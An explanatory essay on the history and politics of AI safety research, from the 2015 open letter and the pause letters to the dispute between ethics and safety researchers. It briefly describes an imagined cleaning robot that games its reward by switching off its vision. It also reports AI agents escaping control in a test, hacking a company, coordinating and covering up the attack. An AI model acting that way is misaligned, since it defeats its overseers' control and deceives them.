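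Bart Selman, who had helped to write the letter, said it was meant partly to calm the hysteria. In Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he called an AI takeover "one angle that you could worry about", but not a big worry for him and his colleagues. The coverage alarmed Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute, who had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible people trying to build something beneficial. Her co-founder Max Tegmark complained that within a day journalists had turned the letter into a warning of a robot uprising. In *Let's Get Prepared!* (2015), he compared safety research to the fire extinguishers and fire codes that people developed after learning to make fire.

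The journalists had some basis for what they wrote, though. Popular Science had criticised other outlets for reading superintelligence into the letter, but had to add a correction after Musk announced his gift in a video and talked about outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. The institute existed to prevent such outcomes, as the BBC reported. A researcher who had signed a mild letter about useful research could find himself described in a newspaper as joining Musk in warning of doom. Musk's money made safety attractive to academics, but his involvement also made it hard to keep the subject separate from alarm.

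### The example of the biologists

Several people compared the Puerto Rico meeting with the one molecular biologists held at Asilomar in 1975. The biologists had already stopped some of their own experiments. At Asilomar they agreed on safety standards that would let most of the work resume, while the riskiest experiments remained off limits. Because they acted before anyone forced them to, they largely wrote their field's rules. It was also hard to call them enemies of biology, since they were restricting their own work.

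A Wired article reproduced in CBN Brasil's *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds* (2015) said that the Asilomar conference had "a much more concrete result" than the one in Puerto Rico. In Puerto Rico, the AI researchers agreed on topics to study and gave up nothing. The letter was therefore easy to sign, but signing it proved little about anyone's willingness to be careful.

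In 2015 safety researchers could hardly have copied the biologists even if they had wanted to. The biologists could name the experiments that worried them, such as putting genes from a dangerous virus into common bacteria, but nobody could point to an AI experiment at the time that might cause extinction. Most of the biologists also depended on public funders who could insist on the new rules, whereas companies were already spending hundreds of millions of dollars on competing AI research.

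In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a private meeting at Asilomar itself, which The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) compared to the biologists' discussion. In 23 principles that went further than the letter, the participants asked developers to avoid cutting corners on safety in a race and called for strict controls on AI that improves itself. But like the letter, the principles did not stop any research, and nobody had the job of enforcing them.

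### Accidents with a cleaning robot

The most influential attempt to present safety as normal computer science was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour caused by a wrong objective, a careless learning process or another mistake in building the system. It illustrates five kinds of problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

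| Problem | What the robot might do | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that way is faster | The objective is wrong |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess | The objective is wrong |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a lost phone because it can't keep asking people what is rubbish | The objective is right but too expensive to check often |
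| Safe exploration | Try out a wet mop on an electrical outlet | The robot learns by dangerous trial and error |
| Distributional shift | Use its office methods on a factory floor | Its training didn't match its new surroundings |

These are obvious faults that a student can start working on. The designer could subtract points for breaking the vase, but an office contains too many breakable things to list. The designer could instead subtract points for any change to the robot's surroundings, measured as the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the present state *s*ᵢ and the starting state *s*₀. But that robot would also try to stop other people from changing anything, and might put a chair back each time somebody moved it to sit down. It would be better to compare the present state with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, though a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying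 a heavy box will drop it. Amodei and colleagues considered several more proposals, each with its own flaw, and suggested experiments.

The vase example, like Russell's river example, describes a system whose objective covers only part of the world and which sacrifices the rest. Amodei and colleagues thus kept the second step of Russell's argument almost unchanged, for readers who might have been put off by talk of superintelligence. They mentioned the third step, resistance to being switched off, only in passing, and left out the fourth, irreversible disaster. They were open about this choice. They cited Bostrom, then wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and agreed with critics that such scenarios could lead to imprecise speculation. They also expected AI to be "overwhelmingly beneficial".

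This approach matched the preferences that Gates and Burns later found among machine learning researchers. It probably contributed to the greater politeness that Krueger noticed around 2016, though AlphaGo's victory over a Go champion that year may also have made people take advanced AI more seriously.

A few years later, Krueger and Andrew Critch wrote in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed AI as an existential risk at length. Safety researchers had plenty of technical agendas by then. The drawback of saying so little about existential risk was that a newcomer could read these agendas and learn a lot about reward functions without finding out why some of the people who wrote them were so worried.

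### Safety becomes an ordinary specialty

As AI safety became a specialty, its researchers gained places to meet and jobs within the wider field. During 2015 the Future of Life Institute ran a booth at one leading machine learning conference, helped to organise a symposium at another and held dinners where grant winners could meet other researchers. A major conference hosted a safety workshop in 2016. By 2022 two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, so a safety researcher could easily work in the same building as capabilities researchers.

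Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, measured part of this growth. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023, followed up references from 11 influential works, and narrowed 2,783 candidates to 383 papers. The number published each year had been rising since 2016. They sorted the papers into eight groups by the risk each one addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that makes mistakes because some of its training examples are mislabelled. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, including systems that modify themselves or resist correction.

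People who worry about extinction can read these results as evidence that researchers have relabelled their existing work. Hobbhahn had seen doctoral students do this on a small scale. Engineers were trying to make classifiers handle bad data long before anyone called it AI safety, and they would have continued without the letter or the grants. If a university or company reports such work as its contribution to safety, it may look as if many people are studying the risk of extinction when few are.

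However, the review's figures probably overstate how much of safety research is about noisy data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is a standard term for methods that tolerate noise. They also left out most work that had not been peer reviewed, including discussions on the internet forums where people concerned about extinction often publish.

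Critch and Krueger considered it an advantage that many principles of existential safety have counterparts in present-day safety and ethics, because this lets people with different worries work together. For example, a method for detecting when a system has entered unfamiliar surroundings could help with both a cleaning robot and a much more dangerous machine. Whether it would help with the more dangerous machine depends on the method, and whether the work is labeled "safety" is a poor guide to that.

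### The norm against slowing down

Until about 2023, most safety researchers also avoided calling for slower progress. In an essay for the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), Scott Alexander, the blogger behind Slate Star Codex, imagined a "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon worked on "fossil fuel capabilities", Greenpeace worked on "fossil fuel safety" and everyone went to the same parties. AI safety and capabilities researchers mixed in the same way, he wrote, even though many safety researchers thought the best hope was to delay superintelligence until somebody knew how to control it. Some people had begun to argue that they should at least "glare a little" at a friend who took a capabilities job.

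In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), who leads AI Impacts' surveys, collected the reasons against trying to slow AI down, three of them from Alexander. The first was that a slowdown would mostly hold back the more careful companies and countries, so reckless ones would win the race. The second was that agreement among all the countries involved seemed almost impossible. The third was that campaigning for slower progress would be "defecting" (the game theory term for betraying a cooperating partner) against friends in capabilities research, whose goodwill helped to get safety taken seriously inside the companies.

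Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher whom Grace quoted, predicted that regulation meant to slow research would fail and would make AI researchers see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Safety researchers had been trying to prevent this reaction since the Puerto Rico conference, and Atkinson's use of the word "Luddite" in 2015 had shown that their fear had some basis.

Grace thought there had been a "quasi-taboo" on the subject, though she warned that she had seen only a small part of a large community. She also suspected less noble reasons. She thought many safety researchers loved technology and found it painful to side even superficially with the Luddites. Some found building minds too interesting to oppose, and others disliked conflict or hoped that advanced AI would arrive in time to extend their own lives. On her account, safety researchers had personal reasons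 to prefer one conclusion, as did the researchers they were trying to persuade.

She gave several answers to the charge of defecting:

- AI researchers don't want to destroy the world, and many of them consider the risk serious, so caution is in their interest as well.
- Nobody has a moral right to endanger everyone else. If safety researchers are afraid of how their friends will respond, they should say "we might get punished" and not accuse themselves of betrayal.
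- The accusation does harm of its own. Capabilities researchers who hear safety people call a slowdown a betrayal are more likely to feel betrayed by one.
- Plenty of people outside the safety community could campaign for a slowdown, and they have no such friendships to lose.

Grace argues convincingly that the word "defecting" is unfair. Her argument doesn't refute Byrnes's prediction, though, because people can see someone as an enemy even when that is unreasonable, and she admits that researchers might react badly. She also concedes that the question would be harder if researchers were sure their work was safe, but replies that few could be so sure when the median researcher gave a 5–10% chance of extinction.

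### Is it a race?

Grace also questioned whether developers are in an ordinary arms race, where each side does best by racing whatever the other does. In her simple model, two sides each decide whether to build advanced AI. Building costs 1 unit, and a side that builds alone takes 10 units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is also some chance *p* of a disaster in which both sides lose 10. Her assumptions give one side these average results:

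| | The rival holds back | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0 | −10 |
| You build | 9 − 20*p* | −1 − 10*p* |

If *p* is below 45%, each side does better by building, whatever the other side does, and this is an arms race. Above 90%, each side does better by holding back, again whatever the other does. In between, each side does best by copying the other. Grace used the example of 50%, where building alone brings an average loss of 1.

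With Grace's numbers, which she stressed were made up, the model favors racing if the danger is below 45%, and most AI researchers put it far lower. But those numbers treat a disaster that kills everyone as no worse than losing to a rival. If the disaster counts as a loss of 170 units instead of 10, building alone stops being worthwhile once *p* reaches only 5%. If the rival is already building, joining in is still worthwhile unless *p* is above 90%, because a second builder adds no danger in this model. Two sides that both fear disaster would therefore want to stop together, but not alone.

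The model is far too simple to settle what anyone should do. But it weakens one excuse for the norm, because asking everyone to slow down is different from asking the most careful company to give up.

### The pause letter

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute asked researchers to add something to their work. In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, it broke the norm by asking some of them to stop. Its new letter asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly.

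The letter had also put the burden of proof on developers. According to the text that Longterm Wiki reproduces, they should build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. The signatories asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation, and didn't want "unelected tech leaders" to make that decision. This was close to McCarthy's fear in 1976 that critics would claim the power to approve research.

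The institute still tried to separate itself from opposition to AI by explaining that it wanted to pause only the race to build ever larger and less predictable models, not AI development generally. Most AI researchers were not training anything remotely as large as GPT-4 and could have carried on as before. But the letter was bound to worry the few who were, and many other researchers built on their models.

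More than 30,000 people signed the letter demanding a pause, but the laboratories ignored it, according to EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy*. Some AI ethics researchers, who had their own complaints against the companies, also rejected the letter. Hinton didn't sign it but did sign the milder statement on extinction two months later, which suggests that the demand for a pause kept some people who shared the concern from signing.

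A conditional pause drew broader support among specialists. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal to link pauses to the results of safety tests, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The sample was small, and it is easy to agree to a pause when nobody has specified how dangerous the capabilities must be. Still, the condition matters because a researcher who thinks the danger is imaginary can accept it and expect never to have to stop.

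In the summer of 2026, the company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* took much the same approach, asking only for the option of slowing down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes the policy specialist Peter Wildeford, who had talked to many signatories, as saying they did not want a pause. One signatory was Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had co-written *Concrete Problems* ten years earlier. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So many capabilities researchers have called for slower progress themselves that it is hard to describe such a call as a betrayal of them.

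Of the 1,134 people who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by the end of its launch day, 267 did so anonymously. They may have feared colleagues' disapproval, or wanted to avoid journalists or trouble with an employer's rules on public statements. The software engineer Robert O'Callahan, who signed under his own name, complained in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that some people assign ulterior motives to anyone who supports regulation or cooperation on safety. He insisted that the signatories he knew were sincere.

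### Does a softened warning mislead?

Nate Soares of MIRI signed the 2015 letter, but ten years later, in *A case for courage*, he urged people who fear extinction to say so plainly. He objects to softened warnings partly on grounds of honesty. Someone who privately expects AI to kill everyone, but talks in public only about accidents and reliability, misleads listeners about what she believes. They will then support measures suited to accidents. A government official who has heard only about a robot knocking over a vase would reasonably think product standards are enough.

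Amodei and colleagues have a good defence against the charge of hiding more extreme worries about AI. They told readers that such worries existed and gave a reason for writing about something else. A scientist doesn't deceive anyone by publishing on a small part of a problem. Many safety researchers also don't believe in doom, so they can't be accused of hiding that belief. Selman, for one, evidently meant it when he said that an AI takeover was not a big worry.

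Soares is more convincing about people who do expect a disaster and choose their words to hide it. Hiding it is also a practical risk. If colleagues later discover that the friendly talk about robustness came from someone who wanted to halt their research, they will have more reason to feel attacked than if they had known from the start. Hobbhahn's gentler opening avoids this risk as long as he answers truthfully when people ask where the problem could lead.

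### Stigma on purpose

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, proposed abandoning the separation between safety work and opposition to AI. In 2023 he predicted that lost jobs, sexual uses of AI and violent attacks would provoke a moral backlash. He argued that if the public came to see AI researchers as evil, families would disown them, landlords would turn them away and investors would leave. Talented people would move to video games or cybersecurity, which pay well and don't carry the same shame. He ruled out violence. At first he took no position on whether a backlash would be good, but when readers asked, he said he would probably argue that it would reduce the risk of extinction faster and more effectively than regulation.

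Miller thought AI researchers would be easy to shame because they were used to admiration. He came from a part of psychology that has long faced moral condemnation, which he believed had stifled promising research. His experience supports his claim that stigma can hold back a field, but it also shows that stigma can fall on work that, in his opinion, doesn't deserve it.

Researchers who take this proposal as an attack on their field are right. It could also make AI more dangerous. Miller observed that stigmatised fields end up with people who are disagreeable and don't care what others think. If shame drove the more conscientious researchers out of AI, those who remained might be less willing to listen to warnings. Safety teams inside the companies would presumably suffer too, since the public is unlikely to distinguish them from their colleagues. Some of Miller's readers added that anger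 about jobs or pornography would not be aimed at the research most likely to cause extinction, and that AI was too profitable for disapproval to stop it.

Grace had included stigma among the possible ways to slow AI down, but she wrote about stigmatising risky actions, which is a narrower idea than Miller's and closer to the biologists' agreement that certain experiments were unacceptable. A researcher can stop a risky experiment and keep her friends and career, but under Miller's proposal she would be stigmatised for as long as she worked on AI.

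### Safety without extinction

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh think safety researchers haven't done enough to separate their work from warnings of extinction. In their view, tying AI safety to existential risk may exclude people who care about safety for other reasons, make the public think safety is only about extinction, and lead people who don't believe the predictions to resist safety measures. They would rather present AI safety as the latest branch of a tradition that includes making aircraft and medicines safe. They don't want people to stop studying existential risk, and think a more varied group of researchers might bring fresh ideas to it.

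Their review supports the claim that much safety research has nothing to do with extinction. It can't show that talk of extinction creates resistance, because they counted papers and didn't survey opinions. Hobbhahn's experience with academics makes that effect plausible, as does the broad support Zhang and colleagues found for safety research when their definition left out extinction. But Field detected no such resistance in a small experiment.

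A defender of the older framing can reply that much of the field grew out of fear of extinction. Musk paid for the first large round of grants because he was afraid that civilisation might not recover from a mistake. If everyone had treated AI safety as a branch of ordinary engineering, the money might have gone to research on noisy data, and hardly anyone might have studied machines that resist correction.

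The choice of framing also matters less for some measures than for others. Developers can justify testing a model before release, or monitoring it afterwards, by pointing to fraud, hacking and malfunction, so sceptics and worried researchers can both support those measures. But supporters of a halt to training the most powerful systems have to explain what kind of disaster would justify it, and for many of them that disaster is extinction.

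## Why do some researchers say that extinction warnings serve the AI industry?

Some critics, many of them AI ethics researchers, think that warnings of extinction help companies sell AI by making it seem all-powerful, and draw attention away from the harm it already does. AI companies did not invent the warnings, though some have probably profited from them. It is much less clear whether the warnings have taken funding or lawmakers' time away from ethics researchers, and three large experiments found no consistent sign that reading about extinction makes people less worried about present harm.

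### Hype, distraction and regulatory capture

The complaint combines three arguments, and many people accept one of them without the others.

Some researchers argue that extinction warnings create hype, because a product that sounds frightening also sounds impressive. An investor who believes that a company's next model could outwit humanity will easily believe that it can do routine work such as handling customer complaints. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists further benefits to companies, including publicity and recruits who want to work on something important. Emily Bender, the linguist who accused "AI bros" of pointing at a monster, is among the firmest believers in this argument. The newsletter *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) quotes her book, which describes doomers and boosters as "two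 sides of the same coin" because both expect AI to become autonomous and powerful.

The distraction argument is that attention and money are limited, and extinction gets more than its share of both. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in 2016 that "hand-wringing" about superintelligence distracted from discrimination by existing systems. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". AI extinction risk had recently been discussed in the White House and 10 Downing Street, according to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial.

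*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, makes this argument in detail. These researchers accepted that a superintelligent system could in principle wipe people out, but they thought it very unlikely. They also expected plenty of warning, because AI will depend on people for electricity, chips and data centres until somebody automates the whole supply chain. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, and funders have to choose what to support. Richards and colleagues compared the risk to a large asteroid strike, which could also end humanity but gets little money because it is so improbable. They objected to making extinction risk a global priority, but they did not want research on it to stop.

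They also described a conflict that more money would not remove. A government that feared a runaway system might restrict the open release of AI models, which could make it harder to keep AI transparent and prevent monopolies. One of the four was a vice president at Google, so people can evidently argue that the warnings are a distraction without distrusting the industry.

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told VentureBeat in 2023 that extinction warnings helped companies claim that they should write the rules for AI. He noted that some people giving the warnings wanted a licensing system, which large companies could afford more easily than small ones. Rules written for a future superintelligence might also leave current products unregulated.

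Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, made the same accusation in October 2026. But in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she described companies lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation". Licensing and self-regulation are nearly opposite policies, so critics need to specify which one a company wants. Otherwise, both support for regulation and opposition to it would count as proof of capture.

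### The reply to the pause letter

The pause letter of March 2023 cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of language models. Four of the researchers who wrote that paper replied within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks that help people recognise synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They said the signatories had written about imagined "powerful digital minds" but had not addressed the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media or the concentration of power.

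Gebru and colleagues objected to hype mainly because it obscures who is responsible for harm. People who imagine a mind inside a chatbot trust its answers too much, and when it does harm they blame the machine instead of the company that built it. Gebru's group wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products produce. They agreed with the signatories that unelected technology leaders should not decide the future of AI. They thought academics who depended on Silicon Valley's money should not decide it either, and that gig workers, artists and others whom AI affects most should have a say.

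This is a good argument for a different kind of regulation, but it does little to show that the letter served the industry. The signatories had asked the leading companies to stop their most valuable work, and the companies ignored them. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's account of AI benefited a narrower group, the supporters of the Future of Life Institute. Her suspicion was not absurd, since Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute and Musk later ran an AI company.

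Some of the anger was about Hinton's past conduct. Meredith Whittaker, whom Google pushed out in 2019, called his warnings a "redemption tour" by someone who had not supported Gebru and Mitchell when they risked their careers. A researcher who lost a job for criticising a company's AI could understandably resent the praise for a famous colleague who spoke out years later.

The one-sentence statement on extinction appeared two months after the pause letter. Sara Hooker, the head of the nonprofit Cohere for AI, described what followed as "almost a topsy-turvy world". She told VentureBeat that people were publicly treating extinction as if it were the dominant view of AI, although it had been a "fringe topic" at a leading machine learning conference that month. The London survey a year later supports her account, since few researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. However,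 people can take a risk seriously without discussing it at conferences.

Hooker also reported that the few people at the conference who talked about extinction said they felt marginalised. Jernite thought the attention to extinction put social pressure on people who studied present risks. Both groups could be right, because safety researchers were a minority at the conference, while ethics researchers were getting fewer headlines.

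### A quarrel between two camps?

Thorin Bristow, Luke Thorburn and Diana Acosta-Navas examined this quarrel by reading research papers, press articles, blogs and social media posts. They described a caricature of each camp, which they call "Ethics" and "Alignment" (safety), and listed the complaints each makes about the other. Ethics researchers accuse safety researchers of elitism, of relying on weak evidence and of taking a disproportionate share of money and influence. Safety researchers complain that their critics dismiss the danger with insults such as "fearmongering" rather than proper arguments.

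Bristow and colleagues then listed seven things the camps share:

- They want AI developers to act responsibly.
- They want to deal with root causes such as competitive pressure and limited accountability.
- They believe that technology companies usually do not take responsibility seriously.
- They support regulation, and often the same proposals.
- They think the subject needs people from many disciplines.
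- They worry about unintended consequences.
- They fear that design flaws will be harder to reverse later.

Most of these are so general that almost anyone could agree with them, including AI companies. The shared distrust of companies is more informative, because people who think a company is irresponsible are unlikely to help market it. The main disagreement is about whether AI could escape control at all. Ethics researchers mostly consider this impossible or extremely unlikely for the foreseeable future, and many of the disputes over money and urgency follow from that.

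The study interprets selected texts, so it cannot show how many people hold these views. Bristow and colleagues also withheld some of their references because the subject is sensitive, which makes the claims that rely on them hard to check. Their claim that the media exaggerate the conflict is plausible, though Roytburg and Miller's count of collaborations suggests that the separation itself is real.

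The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers himself mostly on the safety side. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from ethics researchers, although he had expected each camp to accuse the other of stealing attention. The safety researchers he talked to almost never objected to work on bias or privacy, but they did object to being told to stop talking about extinction.

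Häggström thinks ethics researchers give such poor arguments against the danger being real that their attitude needs a psychological explanation. He speculates, for example, that speakers who keep opening their talks with jokes about the *Terminator* films may end up believing that the subject is silly. His explanation has the same weakness as Russell's suspicion of tribalism, since people can defend sincere beliefs badly. A simpler explanation for the one-sided complaints is that safety researchers were getting most of the headlines in 2023, so they had little reason to complain about ethics researchers.

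Häggström also explains why more attention to safety need not mean less for ethics. Suppose lawmakers spend 100 hours a year on AI, 60 on ethics and 40 on safety. If warnings raise the time for safety to 70 hours and the total stays the same, ethics drops to 30. If the warnings also raise the total to 150 hours, safety still gets 70 but ethics gets 80, up from 60. He cites an analysis in which Grunewald found that attention and resources for AI ethics clearly grew in 2023, after the open letters. That counts against the idea of a fixed total, but ChatGPT was making all AI topics more prominent at the time, and ethics might have grown even faster without the warnings.

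### Does reading about extinction distract people?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on how extinction warnings affect the public. The experiments took place between February and June 2024, with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results.

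Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different harms, how likely each harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows the average effect of the existential headlines compared with no headlines. An asterisk marks results that were still statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

| Rating | February | May | June |
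|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the warnings distracted people, the ratings of immediate harm should have fallen, but they mostly rose slightly. The exception is the 0.42-point drop in May, which barely missed significance after the correction (*p* = 0.051). Hoes and Gilardi's title is therefore a little stronger than that experiment alone supports.

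The larger experiment in June suggests that the drop in May was due to chance. June's effect of +0.11 had an uncorrected *p*-value of 0.45, which implies a standard error of about 0.11 / 0.755 ≈ 0.146. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from roughly −0.18 to +0.40 and excludes a fall as large as May's. The experiments differed, since half of May's participants were British and each rated fewer statements, but nothing in the June data suggests distraction.

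Hoes was not trying to help the people who give warnings. When she announced the result, she called the existential risks "sci-fi doom", which *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* criticized. In a University of Zurich press release, she said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

That caution is right, because the experiments measured only worry. Mark Riedl, a Georgia Tech professor who made the argument about distraction in 2023, had already said that worry was "in infinite supply". He feared losing research funding and government attention, which are limited. Participants can rate both bias and extinction as serious, but a parliamentary committee may have time for only one hearing. Participants also saw a few headlines once, whereas critics complain about years of coverage. The experiments therefore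 address the claim that warnings make ordinary people indifferent to present harm, but they don't test Riedl's claim about resources.

### Is it marketing?

If talk of extinction sold AI, the companies that profit most from AI should talk about it most. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, checked this in The Obsolete Newsletter in late 2024 by collecting public statements from the heads of the largest technology companies. Of the people then running these companies, only Musk explicitly called AI an existential risk. Mark Zuckerberg had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, Jeff Bezos had called it overhyped, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, compared the technology to a microwave oven.

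These statements are good evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy, but weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no huge existing business and needed to persuade investors that AI would change everything. Their leaders did warn of extinction. Sam Altman wrote in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By November 2023 he was saying he did not think everyone would go extinct. One of Lovely's readers argued that this was how someone would behave if he had used fear to raise money and then dropped it when it became inconvenient. Lovely largely agreed that this might have happened, but guessed that Altman had meant what he said in 2015.

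The companies' reactions to actual laws are evidence against a simple story of regulatory capture. Google, OpenAI and Meta all fought California's Senate Bill 1047, an early attempt at binding safety rules. In 2023 Altman supported licensing but also threatened to take OpenAI out of the European Union if it regulated too much. The companies may be seeking rules that suit them, as Jernite suspected, but they treated lawmakers' attempts to act on the warnings as a threat to their business.

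OpenAI has also played down some alarming events. In July 2026 it disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped control during a test and hacked Hugging Face. According to Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, outside investigators later found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated the attack and tried to cover it up. When researchers accused OpenAI's agents of uploading some 2,000 malicious packages to another site, the company insisted that the agents' actions had been "benign". This response would be odd if OpenAI wanted its products to look as dangerous as possible, though a company may care more about avoiding lawsuits than about publicity.

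The claim that the industry invented the danger is wrong. Wiener published his warning in 1960, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out the year before OpenAI was founded. According to openparliament.ca, David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the idea of a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false" because these concerns go back decades. He acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. The age of the concerns doesn't rule that out, since a company can use an old and sincere argument.

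### The argument after Coxon's resignation

Coxon's resignation in September 2026 revived the argument within days, even though he had written, "This is not a marketing stunt", as MacInnes reports in *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*. In *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, the journalist Kat Tenbarge (2026) described apocalyptic announcements as a "tried-and-true way to build market hype" and to influence regulation. Tenbarge was answering anxious readers, some of whom could not see how a company would benefit from saying that its work might end humanity.

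The science writer Philip Ball made a more careful case in two articles. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he argued that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in October, he complained that journalists had assumed that the people making the technology must know best. He wrote that Silicon Valley spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that these men now seem to believe it.

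Ball's version does not require anyone to lie, so Coxon's sincerity and the silence of most chief executives do not refute it. It fits people who spend all day among colleagues with the same beliefs. But it would apply equally to insiders such as Huang who see nothing to fear. It also explains little about Bengio, who spent his career in universities, or about the warnings of Bostrom and Stephen Hawking, which Ball mentions and which came from outside the industry.

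Not everyone who distrusts the companies draws Ball's conclusion. Futrelle, writing in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, saw the summer's hacking incidents as a reason to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. Gary Marcus took a position in between. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he said that constant attention to doom had made AI's present harms worse, but he liked Coxon's post for showing what people inside the companies think.

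The incidents have weakened the argument about hype in one respect. In 2023 a critic could reasonably say that talk of powerful AI made unreliable chatbots sound more capable than they were. That is harder to say about agents that break into real companies. However, Bender and colleagues recommend an article denying that OpenAI's models "escaped containment", and they still consider the evidence for the doom scenarios thin or nonexistent. Someone can accept that the agents are capable and still doubt that their successors could cause extinction.

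### Proposals for common ground

Seth Baum, who had recommended using messengers whom researchers respect, proposed a truce long before the pause letter. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists". He thought a more important division lay between "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, and "intellectualists", who develop it for its own sake. Presentists and futurists could both be societalists and work together on three projects:

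- They could make it normal for AI researchers to care about the effects of their work.
- They could do technical research that helps with both present and future systems. Baum's example was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which had won praise from both sides.
- They could bring people who understand AI into government, and set up institutions that will still be useful when the technology changes.

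Baum suggested starting with present-day issues, because more researchers and officials care about them, and hoped that some of these people would later take an interest in the distant future. His plan would reconcile two groups of critics by uniting them against people who pursue AI for its intellectual interest, a motive he described as a traditional norm of computer science. This risks offending AI researchers, because many who work on capabilities would see themselves as the new opponents.

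Häggström wants ethics and safety researchers to unite against accelerationists, who think the greatest danger is too much caution. He repeats a point Scott Alexander made in 2022, when users had just learned to trick ChatGPT into making racist remarks. Companies cannot reliably control the AI they build, which is a problem both for people who want it to be less racist and for people who fear it will kill them.

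Bristow and colleagues made five practical suggestions:

- Governments and other institutions can give different teams responsibility for different risks, so that nobody has to decide which risk matters most.
- The two camps can work together on particular demands, such as legal protection for independent researchers who test AI systems.
- They can test disputed claims, as Hoes and Gilardi did.
- People can say publicly when the other side is right.
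- The public can have a formal say in how companies design and govern AI.

Safety and ethics researchers could probably agree most easily on legal protection for independent testers, who can look for both bias and signs that a model is escaping control. Safety researchers could also easily concede, as some ethics researchers have asked, that talk of extinction can benefit technology companies whether or not the danger is real.

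Trust is harder to establish. Émile Torres, a critic who has written with Gebru, suspects that safety researchers who now call for a slowdown will join the race to superintelligence as soon as they think they can control it. Joint work on testing would not remove that suspicion, which concerns who should decide whether to build superintelligence at all. The October 2025 call for a prohibition came closer to Gebru and colleagues' position on that question than the pause letter had, because it required strong public support as well as proof of safety.

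## Are safety researchers now treated as part of a movement against AI?

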